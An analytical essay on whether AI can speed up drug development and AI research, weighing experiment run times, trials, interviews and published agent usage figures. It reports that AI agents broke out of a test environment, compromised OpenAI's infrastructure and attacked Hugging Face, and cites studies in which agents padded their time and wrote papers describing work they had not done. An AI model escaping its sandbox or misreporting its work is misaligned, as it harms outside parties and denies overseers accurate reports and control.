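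The 342 days also leave out years of preparation. Scientists had already learned how to stabilise the spike protein of a related coronavirus, MERS, and Moderna had been testing other mRNA vaccines in people since 2015. A developer starting from nothing in January 2020 would have needed much longer. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports a median clinical development time of 7.3 years for infectious disease medicines registered in Europe over a ten-year period. The shortest time was eight months, for the vaccines from Pfizer and BioNTech and from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen.

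### A trial that could take on new drugs

RECOVERY, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments run from the University of Oxford, cut a different set of waits. It was a platform trial, in which several treatments share one comparison group and researchers can add or drop treatments as results arrive. Organisers drafted the first protocol on 10 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient nine days later. On 16 June, 98 days after the draft, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Among patients on ventilators, 29 percent of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41 percent of those given usual care.

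The ethics committee and the regulator handled the application within days. The trial ran in about 176 hospitals of one national health service, so organisers did not have to build a new network. Doctors enrolled patients already in their wards and collected little data beyond what the hospitals recorded anyway. Once the system was running, organisers could test another drug without starting a new trial.

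The 28 days of follow-up could not be shortened without changing what the trial measured, but rentosertib's took 52 weeks. Dexamethasone had also been in use for decades, so nobody had to discover it, manufacture it for the first time or take it through phase 1. Two thousand patients received it within three months because a pandemic had filled the hospitals.

RECOVERY was much slower to get a result for tocilizumab, an arthritis drug. It began assigning patients to the drug in April 2020 and announced in February 2021 that the drug reduced deaths by about four percentage points. Even with the institutional delays removed, the trial needed more than 100 days because fewer patients were eligible, there were few new cases in the summer, and a modest benefit takes more patients to detect.

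### Months saved in design

Rentosertib's timeline provides an estimate of how much AI design speeds up a whole drug project. Insilico Medicine (2026) gives the usual time to a preclinical candidate as 2.5 to 4 years, and *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives it as three to five. Rentosertib's 18 months therefore saved one to three and a half years. With conventional design and the same later stages, the project would take 145 to 175 months instead of 133, so AI design makes it 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Reducing the design time to zero would save only another 18 months.

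These are estimates from industry averages, and a company benefits from being compared with a slow baseline. They also measure only speed. Ren and colleagues point out that a badly chosen target often leads to failure in phase 2, years later. If AI chose targets that failed less often, developers would waste fewer years, which could matter more than a faster design stage. Rentosertib's results so far are encouraging but small. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while the placebo group's average fell by 20 millilitres.

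Another drug, the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, is closer to approval. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* describes its design process as AI-driven. Its developer, Takeda, tested it in nearly 3,000 patients. The FDA accepted the application for priority review in September 2026, and its decision is due in the first quarter of 2027. The main results came after 16 weeks of treatment, since doctors can see within months whether skin has cleared. Lung scarring takes longer to judge, and a better algorithm for designing molecules does not shorten that time.

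### Working around the waits

Amodei accepts that experiments take time, but expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He thinks perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool, drives more than half of progress in biology, so his argument does not require each experiment to run ten times faster. The same few scientists often make these discoveries, which suggests that talent is scarcer than laboratory time. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool, even though no experiment had to run that long. Many such discoveries also don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI systems could work on them at once. Amodei is very sceptical of fitting 100 years of progress into one, because some experiments must follow others and some will fail.

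He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The sample-size formula for tests with customers supports this. If 40 percent of patients die within a year, a trial needs about 1,540 people in each group to detect a fall to 35 percent, but only 43 to detect a fall to 10 percent. AI that designed much better drugs would therefore save a lot of recruitment time.

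A large benefit does less to shorten the search for side effects. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one person in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people. A trial with 43 people on the drug would have a 4 percent chance of seeing one. Even very large trials miss the rarest harms. The FDA paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in April 2021 after six cases of a dangerous clotting disorder among nearly seven million people. A regulator may reasonably accept that uncertainty for a disease that kills most patients quickly, but probably shouldn't for psoriasis.

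Follow-up is a harder limit. Amodei suggests that a very effective drug might take about a year from start to finish, but in the rentosertib trial a single patient's treatment takes that long. Shortening follow-up requires an early measurement that reliably predicts the later outcome. The FDA has accepted such measurements since 1992 through accelerated approval. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that 133 new drugs had used this pathway by the end of 2022. A company can sell a drug based on evidence such as a blood test or a shrinking tumour, but must confirm the benefit afterwards. Patients get the drug sooner, but the wait for confirmation remains, and sometimes confirmation never comes. *FDA Facilitated Regulatory Pathways* describes a fertility drug whose maker gave up the approval because it could not complete the promised trial.

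Anti-ageing drugs show the problem most clearly, as Amodei acknowledges, because ageing takes decades. Insilico Medicine reports that rentosertib lowered patients' "biological age" on six laboratory measures. Researchers have to follow people for years, or find existing records that settle the question, to learn whether a lower reading means a longer life.

Blekhman starts from the same facts but is much less hopeful about the near future. He cites Amdahl's law. If reading papers and forming hypotheses takes 5 percent of a project's time, speeding them up can save at most that 5 percent. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to AI that only helps with those tasks. Amodei means a system that plans the whole research programme, directs the laboratory work and invents new methods. The two disagree more about how many of the mouse experiments a better scientist would need than about how fast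 mice breed, and no one has good data on how many would be needed.

They also partly agree about institutions. Blekhman wants funders to decide within weeks and universities to speed up ethics reviews and contracts, and he doubts that AI will do this for them. His main example is Capable, a start-up that announced a laboratory able to go from AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own mouse facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. These steps removed institutional waits but did not speed up the biology. A one-day experiment can show whether a drug reaches the blood or the right tissue, but not whether it prevents scarring that develops over a year.

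A faster experiment can also be less informative. A reader of Blekhman's essay noted that Robin, an AI system that proposed treatments for an eye disease, had suggested tests on cells taken directly from the eye. The laboratory used a standard cell line instead because it was available and faster to work with. If AI systems produce many more ideas than laboratories can test, researchers will face this choice more often.

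### Learning from famous successes

People remember fast projects that worked, and often the same thing made them both fast and successful. A treatment with a strong effect can be tested on fewer patients, and its results leave reviewers with less to dispute. Anyone who studies only such projects will overestimate how much time the method alone can save.

Several other COVID-19 vaccines failed or arrived later, although their developers faced the same emergency and many had similar public support. Merck dropped both of its vaccines in January 2021 after they produced weak immune responses. CureVac used mRNA, as Moderna did, but its vaccine prevented only 48 percent of cases in the final trial, and the company gave up on it. Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate theirs, and the European Union approved it in November 2022, almost two years after Pfizer and BioNTech's. Trials of COVID-19 treatments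 had a worse record. FDA officials who reviewed them in 2021 found that only about 5 percent of the groups under study belonged to trials that were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer. Most researchers started their trials quickly but learned little from them, although RECOVERY was one of the exceptions.

Insilico Medicine's record has the same bias, because the dates are for rentosertib, the first of the company's 31 nominated preclinical candidates to reach phase 3. Nobody yet knows how many of the others will fail, or how late.

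Official fast tracks seem more effective than they are for a similar reason. *FDA Facilitated Regulatory Pathways* found that drugs with three of the FDA's special designations took a median of 1,624 days from the application for a first human trial to approval, compared with 2,513 days for drugs with none. One of the three, the breakthrough designation, requires early evidence of a substantial improvement, so these drugs would probably have moved faster anyway. Drugs with priority review alone took 3,757 days, longer than those with no designation, but priority review is unlikely to have slowed them down. Among rare-disease drugs approved between 2020 and 2023, *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found a median of 7.2 years of clinical development. The lung-cancer drug adagrasib took 2.9 years, which is too far below the median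 to be a sound basis for planning.

The typical figures, however, are too high to serve as minimum times, because they include queues, pauses for lack of money and months in which a company had little reason to hurry. The longest development in the European data, for the antibiotic oritavancin, took 223 months, or more than 18 years. Very little of that time was spent waiting for patients' skin infections to heal. The drug's makers changed the manufacturing process several times, and an earlier owner applied for approval and then withdrew the application.

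## What AI researchers expect from faster thinking

Drug developers announce when each trial starts and ends, but AI companies rarely publish such dates for their research projects. The people who worked on those projects can instead estimate how much time faster thinking would save. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies.

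The interviewer asked the researchers to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each employee of their company. Each copy had the skills of the person it replaced, thought 30 times as fast, and could do anything a person can do with a computer and the internet. The copies used none of the computing power available for experiments, which kept growing at its recent rate. Each researcher then picked a large project of their own that had taken at least a month and estimated how much sooner the copies would have finished it.

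| Researcher | Speed-up of their own project | Waiting share this would imply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 66% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 48% to 7% |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 9% to 6% |
| 4 | 10 times | 7% |
| 5 | No estimate | |

Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main limit. The last column comes from solving Amdahl's law for the waiting share. With *k* = 30 and a speed-up of *S*,

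*w* = (30 − *S*) / (29*S*).

These shares are only illustrations. "50% faster" could mean 1.5 times as fast, as in the table, or finishing in half the time, which would make the implied share 48 percent instead of 66. The formula also ignores the 30 copies of each person and the nights they would work through. Including them would have a limited effect, because even infinitely fast workers would raise the implied share only to 1/*S*. For a tenfold speed-up, that would be an increase from 7 percent to 10 percent.

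Whether the waits would shrink matters much more. Researcher 4 thought that eliminating bugs would make experiments at least twice as fast, and that better design would at least double their speed again. If the tenfold estimate already included both gains, the waits would fall to a quarter of their old length, and waiting could have taken up 31 percent of the original project. On the other hand, some of the waits that would hold up a fast AI may not have delayed the human team, because the experiment finished while someone was still writing the next program.

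Researcher 3's project had taken eight months. The cautious estimate was three or four weeks, but the researcher thought two to seven days was possible, or about 35 to 120 times as fast. Eight months of work is 1,336 hours, which a copy working round the clock at 30 times human speed could do in 45 hours. Finishing in seven days would therefore leave about five days for waiting, and finishing in two days would leave about three hours. Longer waits would fit only if several copies shared the work.

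### How much faster the experiments could get

The interviewer also asked about specific improvements. The first three rows give the speed-up of the experiments, and the last gives the speed-up of the whole project.

| Improvement | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 | Researcher 4 | Researcher 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bugs | 30% | 1.5–2 times | 2–5 times | 2–5 times | 5% |
| Better design | 15% | Less than no bugs | 2–4 times | 2–5 times | 10–15% |
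| Smaller experiments where possible | 5% | More than no bugs | 10 times | Very large | 15–20% |
| Better use of staff and chips | 20% | Like no bugs | 10–100 times | Little | 5% |

Part of the spread probably comes from the wording. One researcher's definition of a bug included running an experiment and then realising that the question was misguided. Preventing such mistakes would save far more time than preventing coding errors, which waste little time in large runs because researchers usually test the code at a small scale first.

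The estimates are also hard to combine. Researcher 3 thought that better use of staff and chips could make a project at least ten times as fast, but gave about the same figure as a cautious estimate for all the changes together. Either the gains overlap, or the overall estimate left some of them out.

When the researchers called computing power a bottleneck, they could have meant either how long a run takes or how long it waits for chips. One researcher described a backlog of experiments already waiting to run, which a much larger workforce would lengthen unless it chose its experiments better. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* likewise argues that AI companies in general are short of computing power for experiments rather than researchers.

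Some work would avoid most of this waiting. The researchers mentioned writing better prompts, building software that helps a model use tools, and fine-tuning many specialised models, all of which need relatively little computing power. One researcher would have most of the copies write training data for the next model. Another thought that work on robots would still have to wait for real-world data, and that extra thinking would be best used to find faster ways of getting it.

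Thirty copies may also be less useful than 30 times the speed. One researcher warned that the copies might slow each other down by reviewing one another's code. In the usual models of self-improving AI, better algorithms create more effective researchers, who then find still better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds to these models a limit on how far research can be divided up.

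For AI progress as a whole, Forethought summarises the answers as 2 to 20 times the normal pace. Researcher 1 expected three years of progress in two years, which is only 1.5 times the normal pace, but 30 years of progress in ten, or three times. Researcher 4 instead expected the speed-up to shrink over time, with three years of progress in about four months but ten years of progress in three or four years. Researcher 5 thought three years of progress would take one year and ten would take one or two. If ten years of progress took only one year, the last seven would take no time at all, so these estimates are clearly rough impressions.

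Five people are too few for a meaningful average. Even if Forethought had picked them at random, agreement among four of the five would be compatible with anything from 28 to 99 percent of such researchers agreeing. But Forethought found them through its professional contacts, and it thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Because such researchers have less reason to look for obstacles, their agreement about experiments is more informative. Their numerical estimates are much weaker evidence, because nobody compared the estimates with records of the projects and none of the five had worked with anything like 900 times the usual amount of labour.

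### What people do while experiments run

Epoch AI's interviews give a better picture of the work itself. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers and engineers about their daily tasks. Their descriptions suggest that they spend little time planning, though most considered it vital, and a lot of time coding and debugging.

Running large experiments also involves a lot of active work. One participant kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each was due to run. Another launched batches of experiments and checked that hardware faults or errors had not stopped them. A third called "babysitting training runs" very labour-intensive. An AI could take over these jobs and might notice a failed run sooner, but a successful run would take as long as before. Participants who worked on small experiments barely mentioned such tasks.

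Participants disagreed widely about how much time AI could save. One said that an AI able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60 percent of their time, while another expected it to save hours or days in a project of several months. If the automated work took no time, automating 60 percent of the work would make a project with no waiting 2.5 times as fast, but a project that was half waiting only 1.4 times as fast. Owen thinks it is unclear how automating tasks would affect whole projects, and suggests using screen recordings to measure how researchers spend their time.

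Three participants mentioned computing power as an obstacle, but for a different reason from Forethought's group. These three thought AI workers might need so much of it that companies would prefer to use it for experiments. This problem did not arise in Forethought's scenario because the copies had their own supply.

### Three imaginary companies

Having 50 times less time is easier to imagine than having colleagues who think 50 times faster. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 forum post, uses this to estimate how much faster algorithms would improve with automation. It compares three companies with the same total amount of computing.

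| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years of computing | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

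AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 10 million chips and one calendar year to work. Its AI researchers think so fast that the year is equivalent to 50 years of human work. About a factor of three of their speed comes from working without breaks.

Most readers would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to make the same progress. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so the post concludes that automation should make progress at least ten times as fast, with a best guess of 20 times. By the same reasoning, anyone who expects automation to help only a little should expect SlowCorp to do almost as well as NormalCorp. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers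 today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

The inference works only if losing speed hurts about as much as gaining speed helps. The post gives several reasons why this might not hold. For example, a farm with 100 times less water grows much less wheat, but 100 times more water hardly helps. According to the post, AI research is probably not at such a point, because the computing power available to researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making either computing power or labour useless. The post also describes imaginary aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. To them, NormalCorp would look like the automated company, and they could be just as sceptical about it.

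Waiting is a strong reason to expect an asymmetry between slowing workers down and speeding them up. Suppose NormalCorp's projects are 20 percent waiting. Workers 50 times slower would take 40 times as long, but workers 50 times faster would finish only 4.6 times as fast. Slow workers would rarely have to wait for an experiment, while AutomatedCorp's researchers would experience a 90-day training run as 12 years. The post sets this problem aside by telling readers to ignore how long individual runs take and compare only total computing. Its argument is about whether more thinking can get more out of the same chips, and it doesn't show that projects would finish ten times sooner. A company, or the imaginary aliens, could learn how much the asymmetry matters by measuring the share of project time spent waiting.

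A commenter on the post objected that the real limit is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of the largest models. Suppose a company spends a quarter of its annual computing on a final training run, and a useful experiment needs a tenth as much as that run. The other three quarters would be enough for 30 such experiments a year, however many researchers wanted to run them. If the company's computing power and its final run both grew a thousandfold, it could still run only 30. The historical growth in computing would then be weak evidence about what happens when labour grows and the number of large experiments doesn't.

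The commenter's example was training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Nobody could have developed that method on GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, if GPT-2 was too weak to benefit from it. One of Forethought's interviewees had raised the same possibility. The reply on the forum was that AI researchers could aim for a smaller final model, giving up perhaps four years' worth of progress in algorithms, and then run many experiments near that size. The commenter agreed that this was plausible. Aiming for a smaller model would be worthwhile if research at that size went many times faster and the model could do what the company needed.

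Chan and colleagues say that the limited data so far suggest there could be no explosive growth from software alone if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove the problem by themselves, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and final runs by the same proportion. Whether experiments have to grow this way is unknown.

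Their own model of full automation leaves out such limits. In it, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half, and by then the quality of AI software is doubling every two weeks. If training a new model still took three months, most of those improvements would have to reach the AI workers without a new training run.

### Newer surveys and interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five, though these counts may leave out researchers who consider a limit important but didn't mention it. Some participants thought more investment would solve the computing problem, and others saw physical limits. One researcher at a leading company named human time as a key constraint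 that would disappear once AI could judge its own answers.

Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong, but also that strong believers often leave universities to join these companies. Sceptics pointed out that the companies have investors to impress. All of these explanations are plausible, so a small study's result depends heavily on whom it includes. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 25 took part, and all five of Forethought's interviewees had worked at leading companies.

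Forecasters have been more cautious than Forethought's group. METR (2025) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with very good prediction records). According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), they saw an 8 to 20 percent chance that a broad measure of AI progress would grow three times as fast by 2029. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the forecasters' estimate rose to 18 percent if AI beats human researchers on month-long projects. Part of the gap arises because Forethought asked people to assume full automation at 30 times human speed, whereas the forecasters also had to judge whether anything like that would happen in time.

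Surveys of people who already use AI can avoid such hypotheticals, but they often measure something other than speed. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, not how much faster they worked, because people who have AI also take on different tasks. A researcher might have AI build an interactive data display that nobody would otherwise have made, which adds value but doesn't finish the project any sooner. In another survey, Anthropic's researchers estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold, but this may not measure speed either, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the figure as probably too high.

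Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, asked eight biomedical researchers a question much like Forethought's. The researchers considered projects they had led, which had taken six years on average, and judged whether future AI could make mental tasks 100 times as fast and laboratory work 25 times as fast. Seven of the eight thought the figure for carrying out experiments was too high, and all seven who answered said the same about designing them. The researchers found large gains more believable for ethics approval and for writing papers.

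In the study's example, a three-year project contains 24 months of mental work, nine months of laboratory work that AI can speed up, and three months of biological waiting. With the assumed gains, it would take 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up. However, Hebenstreit and colleagues count publication as a mental task, although much of it is spent waiting on institutions. They cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks and another that found a reviewer spends about six hours on each round. If AI did not shorten those 17 weeks, the project would take seven and a half months and the speed-up would be less than fivefold.

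## What logs of AI agents and company figures show about waiting

Forethought's interviewees had to imagine working with AI colleagues, but by the summer of 2026 OpenAI's researchers were working with AI agents every day, and the company had begun to publish figures about it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that by mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of agent running time) for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the hours people worked.

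eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. That is about three agents running during office hours, or one running day and night. Use was very uneven, though. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, while the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October the number had grown again, to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May. The September figure was per human workday. For someone who works five days in seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about eight per workday, so the increase since August was probably larger than it looks.

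### Running time and human work

For the September figure, OpenAI measured how long its agents ran, not how much they produced. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of research output for every day that people work, but an hour of running can be worth much more or much less than an hour of human work.

An hour of agent work can replace more than an hour of human work because agents are fast. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, mainly because they take fewer steps and often write a program in one go. If an agent takes one hour to do a job that takes a person four, 24.8 agent-hours could replace 99 hours of human work. If researchers discard the results of 24 of those agent-hours, the remaining 0.8 replace only about three hours of human work.

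Agents often fail to complete tasks. OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23 and 13 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates how long each request would take a person, separately from how long the agent ran.

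In the six months before the September report, people also intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs help can be left waiting for a person. Suppose an agent would finish an eight-hour task in two hours, but gets stuck halfway and its user takes three hours to notice. The task takes five hours, and the speed-up falls from 4 to 1.6. If the user is asleep, the wait may last all night. OpenAI does not report how long agents waited for help, and some interventions probably corrected an agent that was still working.

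### Does running time include waiting?

In describing its methods, OpenAI does not specify whether an agent's running time includes time spent waiting for an experiment. Suppose an agent spends 20 minutes writing a test, starts a five-hour training run, and checks it for one minute every half hour. Its running time is 30 minutes if OpenAI counts only the time the agent is active, but five hours and 20 minutes if OpenAI also counts the waiting. The same work could therefore count as one-sixteenth or two-thirds of an agent-workday.

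News reports of the November figures suggest the narrower meaning. Infobae uses the phrase "active time", and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes an agent-workday as eight hours of continuous work by AI. But either phrase could also describe an agent that is switched on and waiting for a program to finish, so the agent-workday figures can't be used to estimate what share of their time agents spend waiting.

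OpenAI classified the tokens (pieces of text) that agents used, and monitoring training runs was among the categories that grew most between January and August. Agents use no tokens while they wait idly, so this growth reflects checking rather than waiting. By November, agents succeeded at 79 percent of monitoring tasks without help, compared with 35 percent for launching training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

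Handing over the "babysitting" that one of Epoch AI's interviewees described saves people work, but it shortens the wait only when a run fails.

Agents seem to have almost entirely removed one institutional wait, the wait for a colleague to be free to help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. OpenAI gives no response times, so the hours saved are unknown.

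In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Agents may not be the main reason for the increase, because the company's computing power had also grown significantly. The count also doesn't measure how long each experiment took or how long it queued. OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

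A survey in the November report gives some indication of how scarce computing power already is. OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its people. We would expect staff to give up a larger share of people than of computing power if experiments were already waiting for computing power. However, the questions were hypothetical.

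### The restrictions of summer 2026

OpenAI's September report also contains a clear example of an approval gate, a point that a project cannot pass until someone decides it is safe. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provides isolated computing environments for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Kahn reports that the agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

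OpenAI restored the service with much stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its new model GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments, because early evidence suggested Astra might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

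In the following week, the share of chips going to Astra-class models fell sharply. Their GPU allocation dropped by a further 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures cover only the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. Together they imply the relative sizes of the two groups, with the Astra-class allocation before the restrictions set to 100:

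| GPU allocation | Before 7 August | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

The total fell by only about 2 percent, so the organisation as a whole stayed busy. But if an Astra project's allocation fell by the average for Astra projects, an experiment that had needed 20 more days would now need 49. Some Astra projects probably continued almost as before while others stopped completely. A month after the restrictions began, OpenAI reported that some work was still paused.

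A company can therefore lose almost no computing time while particular projects wait for weeks, just as one AI could keep many hospital programs going without finishing any of them sooner. Anyone who looked only at chip use would conclude that the August restrictions had almost no effect. OpenAI draws the related lesson, for people who want to slow AI development, that computing power blocked from one use will go to another.

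These figures do not show how many projects waited, for how long, or whether the substitute work was worth as much. OpenAI has only anecdotal reports that researchers found other uses for the chips. Part of the fall in Astra work also came from teams having to rebuild their workflows for the new environments, rather than from waiting.

That distinction affects how much time faster workers could have saved. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power used for Astra-class experiments went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures. AI agents could have shortened the pause by writing and testing those measures faster, but OpenAI leaves the decision to resume to people. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects such gates to matter more, with AI progress increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

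### Usage limits in autonomous research

Company totals don't show the waits in individual projects, but a few researchers have published timelines of single AI runs. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had an AI agent choose its own research question, do the study on a laptop, and write a paper. The agent had 12 hours to produce a draft, not counting stops caused by usage limits, which cap how much a subscriber may use an AI service in a given period. Fujimura reported all five runs in the series.

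| Run | Start to draft | Stopped by usage limits | Remaining time | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 11 h 5 min | 1 h 53 min | 9 h 12 min | 17% |
| 15 | 14 h 30 min | 2 h 48 min | 11 h 42 min | 19% |
| 16 | 11 h 46 min | 1 h 53 min | 9 h 54 min | 16% |
| 17 | 7 h 26 min | 59 min | 6 h 27 min | 13% |
| 18 | 18 h 1 min | 6 h 18 min | 11 h 43 min | 35% |

Fujimura calls the remaining 6.5 to 11.7 hours active time, but they are an upper limit on active work. They include the time the agent spent waiting for experiments to finish and any time lost when the AI service was at capacity, which interrupted two of the runs. The true waiting share is therefore higher than the figure in the last column, by an unknown amount.

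Usage limits are institutional waits, and paying more would remove most of them. Working faster would make them longer, because an agent that worked twice as fast would use up its allowance in about half the time and then have to wait longer for the next one.

The agents also needed very little of people's time. No one gave them research advice in any of the five runs, and they never asked for permission. An AI reviewer checked each draft in 20 to 73 minutes, whereas human peer review took 17 weeks in the study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite. But the drafts did not have to satisfy a human editor, and other AI reviewers judged the final papers to be at or near workshop standard, well below that of a leading conference. The projects were also chosen to be quick, with no experiment allowed to run for more than 30 minutes, so they can't show how an agent would fare in a project with a three-week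 training run.

Fujimura relied on logs from a separate managing agent because the research agent's own records contained mistakes. In three runs, after the software had condensed its conversation to save space, the research agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds. The error was tiny, but it is a reason to have something other than the agent track the agent's time.

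### What agents do with extra time

A long log does not prove that an agent was working, or even that it had something to wait for. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three AI agents to work on 222 tasks for set lengths of time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent tried each task three times, and the longest time requested was usually 16 times the shortest. A timer that the agents could not see or change recorded how long they took.

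OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in 4 percent, and mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable about twice as long.

Astra often filled the requested time by going back over earlier work, which it did in 74 of the 158 runs with transcripts clear enough to classify. Another 14 of the 158 ended with the agent putting itself to sleep after it appeared to have finished. Of the 49 runs on practical tasks that ended on time, only 11 had the agent still changing the result, or running a necessary job, in the last fifth of the time. Re-checking can be useful, so not all of the other 38 runs wasted time.

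A sleeping agent in these tests isn't working, and it isn't waiting either, because nothing outside is holding it up. Its idle hours are closer to a person's off-hours. A company that counted those hours as agent-workdays would overstate both the work its agents did and the obstacles they met. But Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the agents to work for the full period, and agents without that instruction have less reason to pad. They also counted an agent as working while it waited for a necessary program, so their study can identify padding but can't measure the share of time agents spent waiting.

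The extra time usually didn't improve the results. On nearly two-thirds of tasks, each agent scored the same when asked to work for the longest duration as for the shortest, and scores rose on only about a quarter. Some gains were large, though. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36 percent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 percent when asked to work for an hour. Comparing scores across durations gives fairly strong evidence because the researchers set the durations and held the task constant. However, each agent tried each task only once at each duration, so luck affects the results for individual tasks.

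Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, looked at longer projects with no time limit. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed follow-up studies to 15 papers, and nine AI agents attempted each study. The 135 attempts took 1,943 hours, or about 14 hours each. None met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an honesty check, often because the agent's paper did not match the code or described work the agent had not done.

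Lee and colleagues used Somers' D, which ranges from −1 to 1, to measure whether longer runs tended to go with better work. At zero, the longer of two runs is equally likely to score better or worse. When they compared different agents on the same paper, the value for meeting the scientists' research requirements was −0.32, which means that the agent that took longer did worse in about two-thirds of pairs, ignoring ties. When they compared one agent's runs on different papers, the value was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

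The first result mostly reflects which agents were slow, since the slowest were also among the weakest. The second mixes papers of different difficulty, which could hide a real benefit from extra time if hard papers both take longer and earn lower scores. Execution time in this study also includes experiments, so a long run may have involved a lot of computing and little thought. The results show that the length of a run is a poor measure of what it achieved, but not that an agent would do as well if someone stopped it early.

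AI agents seem to gain more from choosing well what to test than from running longer. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, built a system that keeps several research plans open and decides which to test next based on earlier results and its remaining budget. On 12 AI research tasks, it scored 10.3 percent higher on average than a simpler system while making 50.6 percent fewer attempts. Each attempt involves writing code, running an experiment and analysing the result, so this is some of the best evidence that extra planning can replace feedback rounds. If every experiment took three hours, making five attempts instead of ten would save 15 hours of waiting.

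The budget counted only tokens, not elapsed time or chip hours, so it is unknown whether the system saved time in practice. Both systems had the same number of tokens, so an agent that made half as many attempts could use about twice as many tokens on each. It might also have chosen longer experiments.

### METR's two-week evaluations

The length of a project may depend little on how fast its AI agents work. METR's evaluations, for example, usually take at least one to two weeks, although the runs themselves should take about a day. Even if the agents finished instantly, METR would save at most that day, which would make a one-week evaluation 1.17 times as fast and a two-week one 1.08 times as fast.

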